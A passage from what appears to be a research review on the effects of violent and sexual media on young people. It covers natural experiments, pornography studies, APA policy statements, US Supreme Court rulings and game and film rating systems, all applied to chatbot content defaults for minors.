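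Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2022), in *Effects of Violent Media Content*, tried to get around this by studying *The Ultimate Fighter*, an American reality show in which contestants fought real mixed martial arts bouts, often with blood and injuries. The show began in January 2005 and brought the struggling Ultimate Fighting Championship into the mainstream. It therefore started a viewing habit that lasted years for many people.

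People who liked violence were presumably more likely to watch, so the economists needed a reason for viewing that was unrelated to violence. They used people's tendency to keep watching the same channel at the same time. The show aired late on Monday nights on Spike TV, a cable channel aimed at men. Two months earlier, the channel had mostly filled that slot with other material, such as a comedy built around a Japanese obstacle-course show. The new show drew more viewers in counties where more people already watched Spike TV at that hour. The economists also adjusted for how much people watched the channel in general, so that they were not just comparing places with more or fewer young men.

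The study used crime reports from 8,750 local police agencies from 2001 to 2016. Crime, particularly assault, fell in places where more people had watched the first season. The fall began in the month the show started and lasted for many years. This is the best evidence from crime records against the idea that repeated exposure to violent media gradually makes a population more violent.

The finding depends on the assumption that crime in these counties would otherwise have followed similar paths. Lindo and colleagues found no difference in trends before 2005, but something else could have made them diverge in the decade that followed. Critics had already raised a similar objection to a study that used the same method to link another television show to falling teenage births.

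The economists also cannot say why crime fell. Fans may have spent more evenings watching fights at home, taken up martial arts or been put off by seeing real injuries. Lindo told PsyPost that each such study applies only to the people and material it covers, and adults watching a televised sport differ in many ways from a teenager acting out a fight with a chatbot.

### Everyday aggression and younger children

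Natural experiments are most informative about sudden, large increases in serious violence. If strongly violent films had raised evening assaults by 1.5% for every million viewers, Dahl and DellaVigna would very probably have detected it. They found a fall instead, so it is hard to argue that such films cause a sharp rise in assaults on the night people see them.

Crime figures probably would not have shown a small rise in the milder aggression that most media studies measure, because a teenager who insults his sister or shoves a classmate after a game seldom appears in police records.

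The evidence is also thinner at younger ages. Among offenders aged 17 to 20, the cinema study estimated that strongly violent films changed night-time assaults by -0.6% per million viewers, with a margin of error from -3.5% to 2.3%, so even for older teenagers the result is consistent with either a fall or a rise. Police record few assaults by 9-year-olds, and in Suziedelyte's survey it was mainly boys aged 12 and over who played more after a release. A developer setting a default for 9-year-olds can therefore learn almost nothing from either study about how violent material affects children of that age.

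## Research on pornography and sexualized media

Research on sexual media and young people covers at least four kinds of material, and researchers have measured different outcomes for each. Public debate often groups together material as different as a leaflet on contraception and a film that depicts a rape.

| Kind of material | What it includes | What researchers have mostly measured |
|---|---|---|
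| Sexual information | Lessons and advice on puberty, contraception, consent and orientation | Condom use, pregnancy, age at first sex |
| Sexualized mainstream media | Advertisements, films, songs and games that present people, usually women, as sex objects | Body image, sexist attitudes, sexual behaviour |
| Pornography | Explicit material meant to arouse | Attitudes, sexual behaviour, sexual aggression, distress |
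| Violent pornography | Pornography that shows coercion or physical aggression | Sexual aggression, acceptance of violence |

*Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (De Roos and Ferrando, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 4,000 scenes from two mainstream pornographic websites, which found physical aggression in 35% to 45% of them. A teenager who reports in a survey that he watches pornography has therefore probably seen some violent pornography, whether or not he looked for it.

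### Why almost all the evidence on minors comes from surveys

An experiment on pornography and teenagers would require showing sexual material to children, who cannot validly consent and might be harmed. Alvarez-Segura, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of pornography consumption on children and adolescents*, conclude that ethical constraints make such experiments impossible. Researchers who study violence can give minors a cartoonish game, but explicit material has no mild version. In the nearest equivalent, a 2015 experiment by Driesmans and two colleagues, adolescents who played a video game with a sexualized female character became more accepting of rape myths, which are false beliefs that blame victims or excuse attackers.

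Surveys are therefore the main source of evidence, and a recent one from Ireland shows how easily their correlations can be mistaken for causes. *Pornography use and its association with risk taking sexual behaviours* (Murphy, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 5,277 pupils aged 13 to 17. After adjustment for age, gender, parental monitoring and other differences, the odds of having had sex without a condom in the past year were 3.38 times as high among those who had viewed pornography. (The odds are the number who did something divided by the number who did not.) But the odds were 4.05 times as high among pupils who had talked to a medical professional about their sexual health, presumably because teenagers who are having sex have more reason to talk to one, not because the conversations lead to unprotected sex.

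The same thing could explain much of the link with pornography, because the comparison included pupils who had never had sex. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 viewers and 100 of 1,000 non-viewers are sexually active, and that 46% of the sexually active teenagers in each group have had sex without a condom. Pornography then makes no difference to condom use among those having sex. Yet 138 viewers and 46 non-viewers report sex without a condom, so the odds are 3.3 times as high among viewers, almost exactly the Irish figure. The 46% comes from the survey, but the numbers of sexually active teenagers are invented. Murphy and colleagues say that their results cannot establish cause.

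Sexual interest may also come before pornography use. A teenager who has begun to think about sex may look for pornography and a partner around the same time, and a man already drawn to violent sex may look for violent pornography.

People's reports of their own sexual behaviour depend heavily on how the question is worded. De Roos and Ferrando asked Dutch university students about specific acts and then asked whether they might ever have raped someone. Of the men whose earlier answers met the study's definition of rape, 64% said no.

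How researchers score exposure also affects the results, as scoring does with noise blasts. Two papers draw on a Spanish survey of 3,607 adults. In *Violent Content in Online Pornography Is Associated with Sexual Health*, men who watched physically violent pornography had almost twice the odds of poor sexual function. In *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*, Estévez-García, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2026) used a graded scale to score exposure among the 2,181 people who had watched pornography in the past year. Those scores had an average correlation of only 0.03 with measures of sexual function and relationships.

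### Sexualized images in mainstream media

*Online Pornography Consumption, Risky Behaviors, and Sexist Attitudes in Adolescence* (Feijóo, Portela and Rial, 2025) describes a long-term study and a later meta-analysis, by Coyne and colleagues, that linked sexual content in the media to earlier and riskier sexual activity. Selection is a serious problem for these findings, because teenagers who are closer to having sex probably take more interest in such content.

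*Does sexualization in video games cause harm in players?* (2022), a meta-analysis by Ferguson, Sauer and colleagues, found that sexualized games had a correlation of 0.082 with lower well-being and body dissatisfaction, and of 0.040 with sexism. Neither was statistically significant, and the better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects. The 0.082 correlation came from only ten studies, with about 2,000 people in all. Judging by its p-value of 0.066, the margin of error ran from about -0.01 to 0.17, which leaves room for an effect that many parents would care about. The correlation is also no smaller than the average that led Prescott and colleagues to conclude that violent games raise aggression.

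In an earlier review, Ferguson (2018) warned that research on sexist games risked repeating the faults of research on violent games, including exaggerated claims based on mixed findings. The warning seems fair, but Ferguson's team should not treat a result just short of significance as evidence of no effect.

### Pornography and teenagers' attitudes, behaviour and distress

In 2016, Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg published the standard review of research on adolescents and pornography, covering twenty years of studies. They found that pornography use was associated with more permissive attitudes to sex, with both committing and experiencing sexual aggression, and, less consistently, with more stereotyped beliefs about men and women.

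In a study typical of the newer work, Feijóo and colleagues surveyed 664 Spanish pupils aged 12 to 17. Those who had viewed pornography in the past year scored higher on traditional sexist attitudes (17.05 against 15.46, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations) but no differently on egalitarian attitudes. The comparison combined boys and girls, although 48% of the boys and only 12% of the girls had viewed pornography that year. If the boys also held more traditional views for other reasons, that would produce part of the gap.

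Studies that follow teenagers over time should be more informative. In a 2017 review, *Longitudinal Associations between the Use of Sexually Explicit Material and Adolescents' Attitudes*, Koletić called for more rigorous ones. Mestre-Bach and Potenza, in *Adolescents, Pornography Use, and Problematic Pornography Use* (2025), found 44 longitudinal studies, on outcomes from sexual aggression to school performance. Some found significant links between pornography use and these outcomes, and others did not. Alvarez-Segura and colleagues, who are worried about pornography, accept that long-term studies often fail to confirm broad harm to mental health or sexual satisfaction.

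Findings on distress are mixed. Mattebo, Tydén and colleagues (2018), in *Pornography consumption and psychosomatic and depressive symptoms among Swedish adolescents*, surveyed 877 pupils in 2011 and found that heavier viewing predicted more psychosomatic symptoms two years later, though only 462 of the pupils took part in the follow-up. Croatian research cited in *Influence of Smartphone Usage on development of Sexuality among Late Adolescent Boys* found no significant worsening in well-being, depression, anxiety or self-esteem.

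Piwowar, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic Pornography Use Among Swedish Adolescents*, found that 19% of boys and 4% of girls aged 16 to 19 had difficulty refraining from pornography or stopping once they started. These teenagers had more symptoms of trauma than their peers. The boys were more likely to have suffered physical abuse by an adult (25% against 16%), and the girls sexual abuse (52% against 35%). Pornography may have made some of them unhappy, but it is at least as plausible that unhappy teenagers use it to cope.

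Alvarez-Segura and colleagues propose that pornography can itself traumatise a child, much as witnessing violence at home can, though they say it is too early to affirm this. In an American survey they cite, 12% of male college students and 19% of female ones said that pornography they saw before 18 had affected them strongly, and many recalled shock, guilt or shame. Fright and shame are easier to believe in than a lasting change of character, because the person affected can report them directly. They are also a reason for particular care with a 9-year-old, who is less likely than a 16-year-old to know what the material is about.

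The findings are mixed. *Adolescents' Online Pornography Exposure and Its Relationship to Sociodemographic and Psychopathological Correlates*, a study of six European countries, found that exposure was associated with rule-breaking and aggression but also with greater social competence. A 2026 research plan, *Sexual Well-Being of Young People in Times of Widespread Pornography Use*, cites a Swedish national study that found mostly positive effects, and says that the overall impact on young people has yet to be established. In contrast, the Wheatley Institute and Institute for Family Studies (2025) argue that most of the evidence shows significant harm to minors' development.

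Research on children under 12 is the scarcest. *Associations between young people's internet pornography use and psychosexual well-being*, a recent systematic review, covers 27 studies and 30,023 people, all aged 16 to 25. Yet 18% of the Irish pupils said they had first watched pornography at 12 or younger.

### Sexual aggression and the difference that violence makes

Meta-analyses of pornography and sexual aggression report stronger associations than those on violent games. *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 studies from seven countries and found an average correlation of 0.28 between watching pornography and committing sexually aggressive acts. The link was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring someone, than for physical aggression, and violent content seemed to strengthen it.

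Researchers on both sides of the dispute over games have since joined the one over sexualized media. Burnay, Kepes and Bushman pooled 166 studies with 124,236 participants in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*. Their definition of sexualized media ranged from scantily dressed characters to hard-core pornography.

| Outcome | Average r, sexualized media | Average r, violent sexualized media |
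|---|---|---|
| Aggressive behaviour | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Aggressive thoughts | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Aggressive attitudes | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| All outcomes together | 0.15 | 0.25 |

For sexualized media, the average effect was 0.14 in experiments, 0.17 in one-off surveys and 0.11 in studies over time. Burnay and colleagues regard this agreement between methods as support for a real effect. The experiments avoid selection effects, but many measured aggression with tasks such as giving electric shocks, which raise the same doubts as noise blasts. The effect did not vary with participants' average age, but outcomes and material differed so much between studies that a real difference by age could easily have been hidden.

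Two further results suggest that sexual content in itself is not the main problem. Media that combined sex and violence had barely more effect than media with violence alone (0.07, with a margin of error from -0.03 to 0.17). Sexualized media that portrayed characters negatively, for example by degrading them, was associated with aggressive behaviour (0.22), while the link for other sexualized media was small and uncertain (0.08). Printed material had an average effect of 0.14 across all outcomes, close to the 0.19 for film, so a developer cannot assume that text is harmless.

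Christopher Ferguson and the criminologist Richard Hartley were more sceptical. They examined more than 50 studies going back to the 1970s, according to Hartley's university (UTSA, 2020). *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020) reports that weak methods were very common and that non-violent pornography was not associated with sexual aggression. Longitudinal studies offered particularly little evidence of a link. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with aggression, but they could not tell whether it made men aggressive or aggressive men chose it. They also found that sexual aggression tended to be lower in populations where pornography was more available, but this comparison is as hard to interpret as the fall in crime while gaming spread.

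The two meta-analyses addressed somewhat different questions. Burnay and colleagues included attitudes, laboratory tasks and fairly mild images, while Ferguson and Hartley focused on pornography and sexual aggression. The two teams still agree that violent pornography has the stronger link.

### Who shows the link with violent pornography

*The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, surveyed almost 2,000 heterosexual men. Those who watched violent pornography more often were slightly more likely to have committed sexual violence in the past year. Hostile attitudes towards women and a detached attitude to sex accounted for part of this link. How often the men watched pornography overall made no significant difference.

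This resembles the pattern predicted by the confluence model, a theory of sexual aggression developed by the psychologist Neil Malamuth and colleagues. According to the model, men become sexually aggressive mainly when they are hostile towards women and also prefer impersonal sex. Pornography adds to the risk mainly in men who already have both traits, and adds little for most men.

De Roos and Ferrando tested two other conditions among 677 Dutch students, about 200 of them men. They asked how realistic the students thought pornography was, and how far their three closest friends would agree with rape myths. Among men whose friends rejected the myths, watching violent pornography was not linked to sexual aggression. Among men whose friends' acceptance of the myths was average or higher, there was a link if the men thought pornography was at least moderately realistic, and it was stronger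 the more realistic they thought it was. Among women, there was a link only when their friends were unusually accepting of rape myths.

These findings are plausible, but some of the answers may be unreliable. A third of the men gave answers that met the study's definition of rape. In the Swedish survey by Piwowar and colleagues, fewer than 2% of boys reported any non-consensual sexual act against another person. The questions and ages differed, but the gap is so large that some of the Dutch students may have answered carelessly or as a joke. Men who chose the most extreme option for every question would create a correlation between watching violent pornography, believing rape myths and committing rape, even if none of their answers were true.

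Estévez-García and colleagues' Spanish scale measures exposure better than a single question does. It separates ten kinds of content and grades them from non-violent to physically violent. Including scale scores increased the explained variation in committing sexual violence by 20 percentage points and in suffering it by 9 points. The link with suffering violence is a reason to avoid a simple causal reading, because a viewer's habits do not make another person attack them. Shared circumstances, such as a violent relationship or a risky social circle, may explain both the viewing and the violence.

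All of these participants were adults. The most relevant result for minors comes from Ybarra and colleagues, who followed children and adolescents over time and found that violent pornography predicted later sexual aggression, while other pornography did not. This order makes it less likely that the aggression came first, but an existing interest in coercion could still have led to both. Researchers could learn more by applying the Czech games study's within-person method to violent pornography, with a measure as detailed as the Spanish study's.

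### Weaker designs and wider agreement

Research on violent media includes randomised trials in adults, a preregistered survey of teenagers, and natural experiments based on film and game releases. Research on minors and pornography has no comparable experiments, and many of its surveys collected answers from each person only once. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States* (2026) describes research on pornography across the lifespan as limited.

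Far more people think companies should keep pornography from 14-year-olds than think they should keep violent games from them. Many American states require pornographic sites to check ages, and Spain restricts pornography to adults. Measured harm alone would be hard pressed to explain this difference. Most supporters of the restriction would probably not change their minds if a better study found no effect.

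### Reasons that do not depend on measured harm

Consent is the strongest of these reasons. An adult who draws a child into a sexual exchange wrongs the child, even if no questionnaire could detect an effect ten years later, because the child does not understand enough to agree to it. This argument applies more directly to roleplay, in which the minor takes part, than to a passage in a novel that the minor reads alone. The company that built a chatbot and decided what it may do with a child is still responsible for the exchange, even though the chatbot is not an adult with desires of its own and no person typed the replies.

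One concern about pornography is the exploitation of the people shown in it. The campaign group Fight the New Drug cites interviews by Donevan in which current and former performers described sexual exploitation and trafficking as common. Such interviews cannot establish how common these abuses are. Written stories have no performers, but the concern applies fully to sexual images of real people, including artificial images. Alvarez-Segura and colleagues point out that the person depicted is real even when the image is digital.

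Parents also have a claim to decide when and how their children encounter sexual material. A chatbot that produced it by default would take that decision away from them, usually without their knowledge. In a survey cited by Alvarez-Segura and colleagues, 75% of parents believed that their children had never seen pornography, but teenagers report far more exposure than that. Parents have less authority over older teenagers, who have a growing claim to privacy. Sweden's age of consent is 15, so a single rule for everyone under 18 covers some people who can legally have sex.

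Finally, a society may want to uphold certain norms about sex, such as mutual respect, whether or not breaking them causes measurable harm. The philosopher Rae Langton defended a version of this idea in 1993, arguing that pornography can itself be an act that subordinates and silences women, apart from anything viewers do later. Ferguson accepts a milder version. He told PsyPost, in *Sexualized video games are not causing harm to male or female players*, that better representation of women in games can be worth campaigning for even if sexualized games do no harm. He objects to campaigners who misrepresent the evidence to get it.

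Norms are the least reliable of the four reasons, because people disagree about them. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in 1981 that the state should not restrict what adults read merely because others despise their way of life. That argument has less force for children, but a developer who follows prevailing norms might still make the mistake he warned about, by treating a story about two men on a date as more adult than the same story about a man and a woman.

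### Sexual information and young people who are gay, lesbian or transgender

None of these reasons justifies withholding sexual information. It is not meant to arouse, exploits nobody and helps young people refuse sex they do not want. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which sexual health education improved condom use and reduced teenage pregnancy. They also cite American studies that linked open discussion with parents to having sex for the first time later and using contraception more. In their own survey, pupils who had received sexual health information at school were no more likely than other pupils to have had sex without a condom.

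Equimundo (2024), an organisation that works with men and boys on gender equality, reports that full sexuality education is still rare in schools worldwide and that adolescents look online instead. About 15% of the Irish pupils had used pornography to learn about sex. In a British survey cited in the Swedish and Belgian research on young people's sexual well-being, 55% of men aged 18 to 25 said pornography was their main source of sex education.

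Teenagers attracted to their own sex have particular reason to look online because lessons and parents may not tell them about relationships like theirs. Feijóo and colleagues note that pornography has traditionally served as their education when nothing else was available. Transgender teenagers may face a similar gap. Their questions about puberty or their own bodies can contain the same words as a request for explicit material, so a safeguard that reacts to those words would withhold help from teenagers who have few other places to find it.

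Education may also reduce whatever harm pornography does. De Roos and Ferrando describe a long-term study by Vandenbosch and van Oosten in which lessons about pornography weakened the link between watching it and holding sexist views. A chatbot could offer a 14-year-old something similar by explaining that pornography is staged and that sex with a real partner requires consent. If it refuses to discuss condoms, the teenager may turn to pornography, which rarely shows them.

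## How professional bodies, courts and rating boards acted on disputed evidence

Like AI companies now, psychologists' associations, courts and rating boards have had to make decisions about violent and sexual media before researchers agree about the harm. The associations have told the public what the evidence meant, courts have decided how much proof a government needs before it restricts what minors can buy, and rating boards have put an age on every game and film they were sent.

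### Three statements on violent games

In August 2005, the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for psychologists in the United States, adopted its first policy on violent games, the *Resolution on Violence in Video Games and Interactive Media*. The APA said research suggested that playing these games increases aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, angry feelings and bodily arousal, and makes players less helpful. It added that games might do more harm than television because players practise the violence and are rewarded for it. The APA resolved to campaign for less violence in all games marketed to children, and for a rating system that accurately described what games contain.

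The resolution hedged several of these claims, but it omitted the size of the effects and the fact that some studies had found none. It also did not distinguish ordinary aggression from violent crime. Wild (2005) reported at the time in *Kids get aggressive after video games* that the long-term effects were unknown and that many people considered the research too mixed to settle the question. In an essay reposted by Brewminate, Christopher Ferguson says that he and a colleague later examined internal APA documents and found that the association had ignored inconsistencies in the data.

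Politicians were hearing even stronger claims. In *Teaching us to fear*, Markey and Ferguson (2017) quote Hillary Clinton as saying that violent games increase aggression as much as lead lowers children's IQ. These outcomes are very different, because lead poisoning can permanently damage a child's brain, while many game studies measured how people behaved a few minutes after playing.

In 2013, while an APA task force was reviewing the association's 2005 policy, about 230 scholars signed an open letter, published as *Letter to APA on policy statement on violent media* (Ferguson, 2013). The signatories, who included the psychologist Steven Pinker, wrote that the policy had drawn strong conclusions from weak or inconsistent evidence. They did not claim that violent games were harmless, but said responsible scholars could argue in good faith for or against harm. They objected in particular to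 the use of simple correlations, which may arise only because boys are more aggressive than girls and also play more violent games. They urged the APA to stop issuing declarative statements on the subject.

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued a new policy on violent video games in 2015. Its task force had pooled 31 studies and concluded that violent games were a risk factor for aggression, but that there was too little research to draw conclusions about criminal violence. The policy described the link with aggressive behaviour as "one of the most studied and best established", according to Stetson University's *Chris Ferguson and the Myth of Video Game Violence* (2019).

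Some critics attacked the task force's independence. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Experts Pick Apart APA Report on Video Game Violence* (2015) reports that two task force members had already signed a brief in a Supreme Court case about violent games. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to the sceptics. In 2017 a committee of the APA's own media psychology division asked journalists and officials not to blame crimes on violent media. Ferguson chaired the committee, and its members included Patrick Markey, Andrew Przybylski and Malte Elson.

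*Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, a 2020 reanalysis of the task force's data, reports that the original meta-analysis was hard to reproduce because it included some studies that did not appear to contain relevant data and left out many that did. This is a more serious problem, because a professional body can defend a debatable conclusion much more easily than a calculation that other researchers struggle to repeat. Ferguson, who led the reanalysis, then overstated its result. He said that violent games "do not appear to be linked to aggression", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2020), although his paper had found small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings.

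GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reports that journalists and politicians had cited the APA's 2015 policy as evidence that games cause mass shootings. In its March 2020 revision, the APA warned against using the policy this way.

| Year | On aggression | On serious violence |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Research suggests that violent games increase it | Not separated from aggression |
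| 2015 | The link is among the "best established" | Too little research on criminal violence |
| 2020 | A "small, reliable association" with outcomes such as yelling and pushing | Not enough evidence that games cause it |

The APA's position changed less between 2015 and 2020 than many readers thought. The Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) welcomed the revision as a slow reversal, but compared an old sentence about aggression with a new one about violence. Others took the revision as proof that games do not cause violence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) objected that insufficient evidence of a link does not show that there is none.

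The APA could have avoided much of this confusion by saying in 2005 that the measured effects were small and mostly concerned mild aggression. It could still have advised parents to be careful. Przybylski and Weinstein attribute its stance to the precautionary principle, which supports protective measures against a plausible risk before the science is settled. Precaution is a respectable reason for advice, but an organisation that relies on it should say so and not overstate how certain the science is.

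Government reviews in Australia and Sweden were more cautious. Australian reviewers called the evidence contested and inconclusive in 2010. The Swedish Media Council reported in 2011 that violent gaming and aggression were correlated but that the studies could not show that one caused the other. Australia still introduced an adults-only category for games in 2013, which was consistent with its review because a government can consider a game unsuitable for children without claiming that it makes them violent.

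### How much proof American courts required

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including books, films and games. Judges use three main tests, which require different levels of justification for a restriction, and the choice of test often determines the outcome.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
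| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity | Any reasonable basis for the law | *Ginsberg* (1968) |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens protected speech only incidentally | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | *Paxton* (2025) |
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive way to serve it | *Brown* (2011) |

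In *Ginsberg v. New York*, a shopkeeper had sold a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old. New York banned the sale of such material to anyone under 17, even if adults could legally buy it. The Supreme Court doubted that the harm to minors was an accepted scientific fact but upheld the law. The justices reasoned that the Constitution does not protect obscenity and that a state may define obscenity more broadly for minors than for adults. It was therefore enough that it was "not irrational" for New York's legislators to believe the material was harmful.

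As the Court now describes the test, a state may keep sexual material from minors only if the material appeals to their sexual interest, depicts sexual conduct in a way that is patently offensive for them, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. A frank explanation of contraception is protected. In 1997 the Court struck down a federal internet law partly because its ban on "indecent" messages covered large amounts of material with educational value.

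California tried the same approach for violence. A 2005 law banned the sale or rental to minors of games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being", if the game also met tests modelled on those for obscenity. Shops faced fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court ruled against the law by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), with five of the seven justices doing so because they found that it restricted protected speech.

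Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the five-justice majority, said that obscenity covers only sexual conduct and that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He cited *Grimm's Fairy Tales*, in which Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven. California argued that games are different because the player takes part, but Scalia replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since at least 1969.

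California therefore had to meet the strictest test, under which the state bears the risk of any uncertainty. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Scalia found that the studies by Craig Anderson and others did not prove that violent games made minors aggressive and showed tiny effects at best. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson also acknowledged similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even from a picture of a gun, yet California restricted neither. Scalia also thought it odd, if the games were a serious danger, that the law let a parent, aunt or uncle buy them for a child.

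Scalia's opinion is less fair to the research when it repeats a lower court's claim that nearly all of it was correlational. Psychologists had run many randomised experiments by then, including the one that produced the "explo_e" result. Scalia also makes a stronger objection, that the experiments measured trivial outcomes. The ruling did not find that violent games are safe. Scalia wrote that perhaps they do present a problem, and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them.

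Two other justices disagreed with him on points that matter for new media. Justice Samuel Alito thought California's law too vague, but warned the Court not to assume that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. That caution applies to chatbot roleplay, which resembles both a novel and a game but is not quite like either. Justice Stephen Breyer would have deferred to the legislature and upheld the law. He cited the APA's 2005 resolution in support, though he admitted that he could not say which side's studies were right. An overconfident statement from a professional body can therefore influence people who cannot check it.

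The Supreme Court case *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) was again about pornography. It concerned a Texas law that required commercial websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's content was sexual material harmful to minors. Sites that failed to do so faced penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors saw the material. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time of the ruling.

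The Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state that may keep such material from minors may also require proof of age, as it does for alcohol or a driving licence. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the check burdened adults' right to the material only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, because the law impeded adults' access to protected speech because of its content. She accepted that the material could harm children. The law's sponsors had called pornography addictive and harmful to the developing brain, but the case did not depend on proof of either claim.

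The two sides also disagreed over whether the law covered only material that is obscene even for a 17-year-old, or anything that would be obscene for a toddler. Thomas, writing for the Court, left the question open but doubted that the law could apply to an ordinary film rated PG-13 or R. *Paxton* offers little guidance to a company choosing between one sexual-content rule for all minors and separate rules for 9-year-olds and 14-year-olds.

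### Why the law treats sex and violence differently

American courts require more proof of harm to restrict violent media than to restrict pornography, even though the research on minors and pornography is weaker. The difference comes from legal history, not from which material does more damage. Lawmakers have restricted obscenity since before the First Amendment existed, and judges treat that history as a reason to leave it unprotected, but there is no such history of restricting violent stories.

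A court bound by precedent has to respect this tradition, but other people don't. The strongest reasons for keeping sexual roleplay away from children, such as their inability to consent, would hold even if judges had always protected obscenity. Similarly, violent scenes are not all suitable for a 9-year-old just because courts have no tradition of restricting them.

These rulings limit what governments may do, not what companies may choose to do. OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse to write a gory scene for a 14-year-old without proving that gore causes aggression, just as a shop may decline to sell him a violent game. Scalia's complaint about Bugs Bunny is still relevant to companies. If a company says it blocks violent fiction because of measured harm but allows equally violent material in another form, people will reasonably doubt that explanation.

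### How boards choose an age

The American games industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after the congressional hearings on *Mortal Kombat*. Most European countries use Pan European Game Information (PEGI), which began in 2003. Film rating boards are older, and the present American system dates from 1968.

| System | Age categories | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
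| ESRB, for North American games | Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen, Mature (17+), Adults Only (18+) | For boxed games, trained raters review the publisher's answers and footage of the most extreme content |
| PEGI, for European games | 3, 7, 12, 16, 18 | The publisher answers a questionnaire and outside examiners check the result |
| Motion Picture Association, for American films | G, PG, PG-13, R, NC-17 | A panel of parents judges what most American parents would think |
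| British Board of Film Classification | U, PG, 12A or 12, 15, 18 | Staff apply guidelines that the board revises after consulting the public |

The game boards also label content such as violence, sex, strong language or gambling, so a parent who minds gore but not swearing can use the labels as well as the age rating. PEGI rates violence largely by how realistic it is. A game rated 7 may contain unrealistic violence without much detail, and one rated 12 may show somewhat more graphic violence against fantasy characters. At 16 the violence can look realistic, and the 18 category includes gross violence and the killing of defenceless people.

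These distinctions are sensible, but no study has found that realistic violence becomes harmless at 16. The boards mostly rely on what parents and the wider public consider suitable. The British board consulted about 12,000 people before revising its guidelines in 2024, and as a result became stricter about some violence and sex scenes and more lenient about some references to cannabis. The Netherlands is a partial exception, because researchers helped design its national film and television ratings around content that studies had linked to fear or aggression. PEGI borrowed from that system. Such research can help identify which features to ask about, but it cannot establish the exact age at which each becomes acceptable.

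Disagreements between boards show most clearly how much norms matter. French cinemas could admit 12-year-olds to the French film *Blue Is the Warmest Colour* (2013), which contains long sex scenes, while the American board rated it NC-17, which excludes everyone under 18. The ESRB made a similar judgement about sex in 2005. It had rated *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* Mature, although players could kill passers-by throughout the game, but changed the rating to Adults Only after people found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene.

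A rating describes content and an expectation about age, so a new study of aggression cannot refute it. For this reason, the boards have not had to make the kind of correction the APA did. Their weakness is that norms can shift without parents noticing. In 2013, Brad Bushman and his colleagues reported that gun violence in popular PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985. Whatever the effect on teenagers, a parent who remembered the PG-13 films of the 1980s would have misjudged what the label allowed by then.

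### Whether shops and parents use the ratings

No federal law requires American shops to follow ESRB ratings, so the industry's system depends on their cooperation. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested it by sending children aged 13 to 16 to buy M-rated games without an adult. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded, compared with 20% in 2009 and 13% in 2013. The Supreme Court cited a 2005 study in which about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to underage customers. The voluntary system had become about as effective as a law, which helped persuade the Court that California did not need a law on game sales.

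Fear of legislation may explain part of the improvement, since several states passed laws on violent games in those years. The tests also covered only shops. When a teenager downloads a game from an online store, no cashier checks their age, and the main barrier is any parental control set up on the console.

Surveys commissioned by the ESRB usually find that about three-quarters of parents regularly check ratings before buying a game. The true figure is probably lower, because the board has an interest in a good result and parents may want to sound responsible. Data on what teenagers play are less encouraging. In the British survey by Przybylski and Weinstein, nearly two-thirds of the games that 14- and 15-year-olds said they played most carried PEGI's violence label. Many of these would have been suitable for their age, because PEGI uses the label on games rated as low as 7. But the most-played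 games also included some rated 18, such as *Grand Theft Auto V*.

Some of those teenagers will have had a parent's permission. A rating system is meant to inform parents and leave the choice to them, so this counts as success. A parent who knows their 15-year-old is calm may reasonably allow a game that the board recommends for adults. A chatbot's default can leave parents a similar choice if they can see what it permits and change it.

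### Whether labels attract children

A label meant to help parents keep a game from children may make children want to play it more, which psychologists call the forbidden-fruit effect. In 2009, Marije Nije Bijvank, Bushman and two colleagues tested this with 310 Dutch children and teenagers aged 7 to 17. They read descriptions of invented games and rated how much they wanted to play each one. A higher age rating or a violence label made the same game more attractive, even to the youngest children.

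The experiment shows that labels can change what children say they want, but not that labels increase what they play, because a child who wants a game still needs money and often a parent's consent. Another Dutch team, led by Jordy Gosselt, looked for the effect in 2012 and did not find it. The evidence is therefore too weak to justify abandoning labels, which are clearly useful to parents.

The wording of a label may also matter. In a 1996 television study by Bushman and a colleague, warnings that a programme might be harmful made people more interested in violent films, while labels that only described the violence did not. This suggests that a chatbot that must decline part of a teenager's request should avoid saying the material is too dangerous for anyone under 18. It could briefly say what it will write instead, then continue the story.

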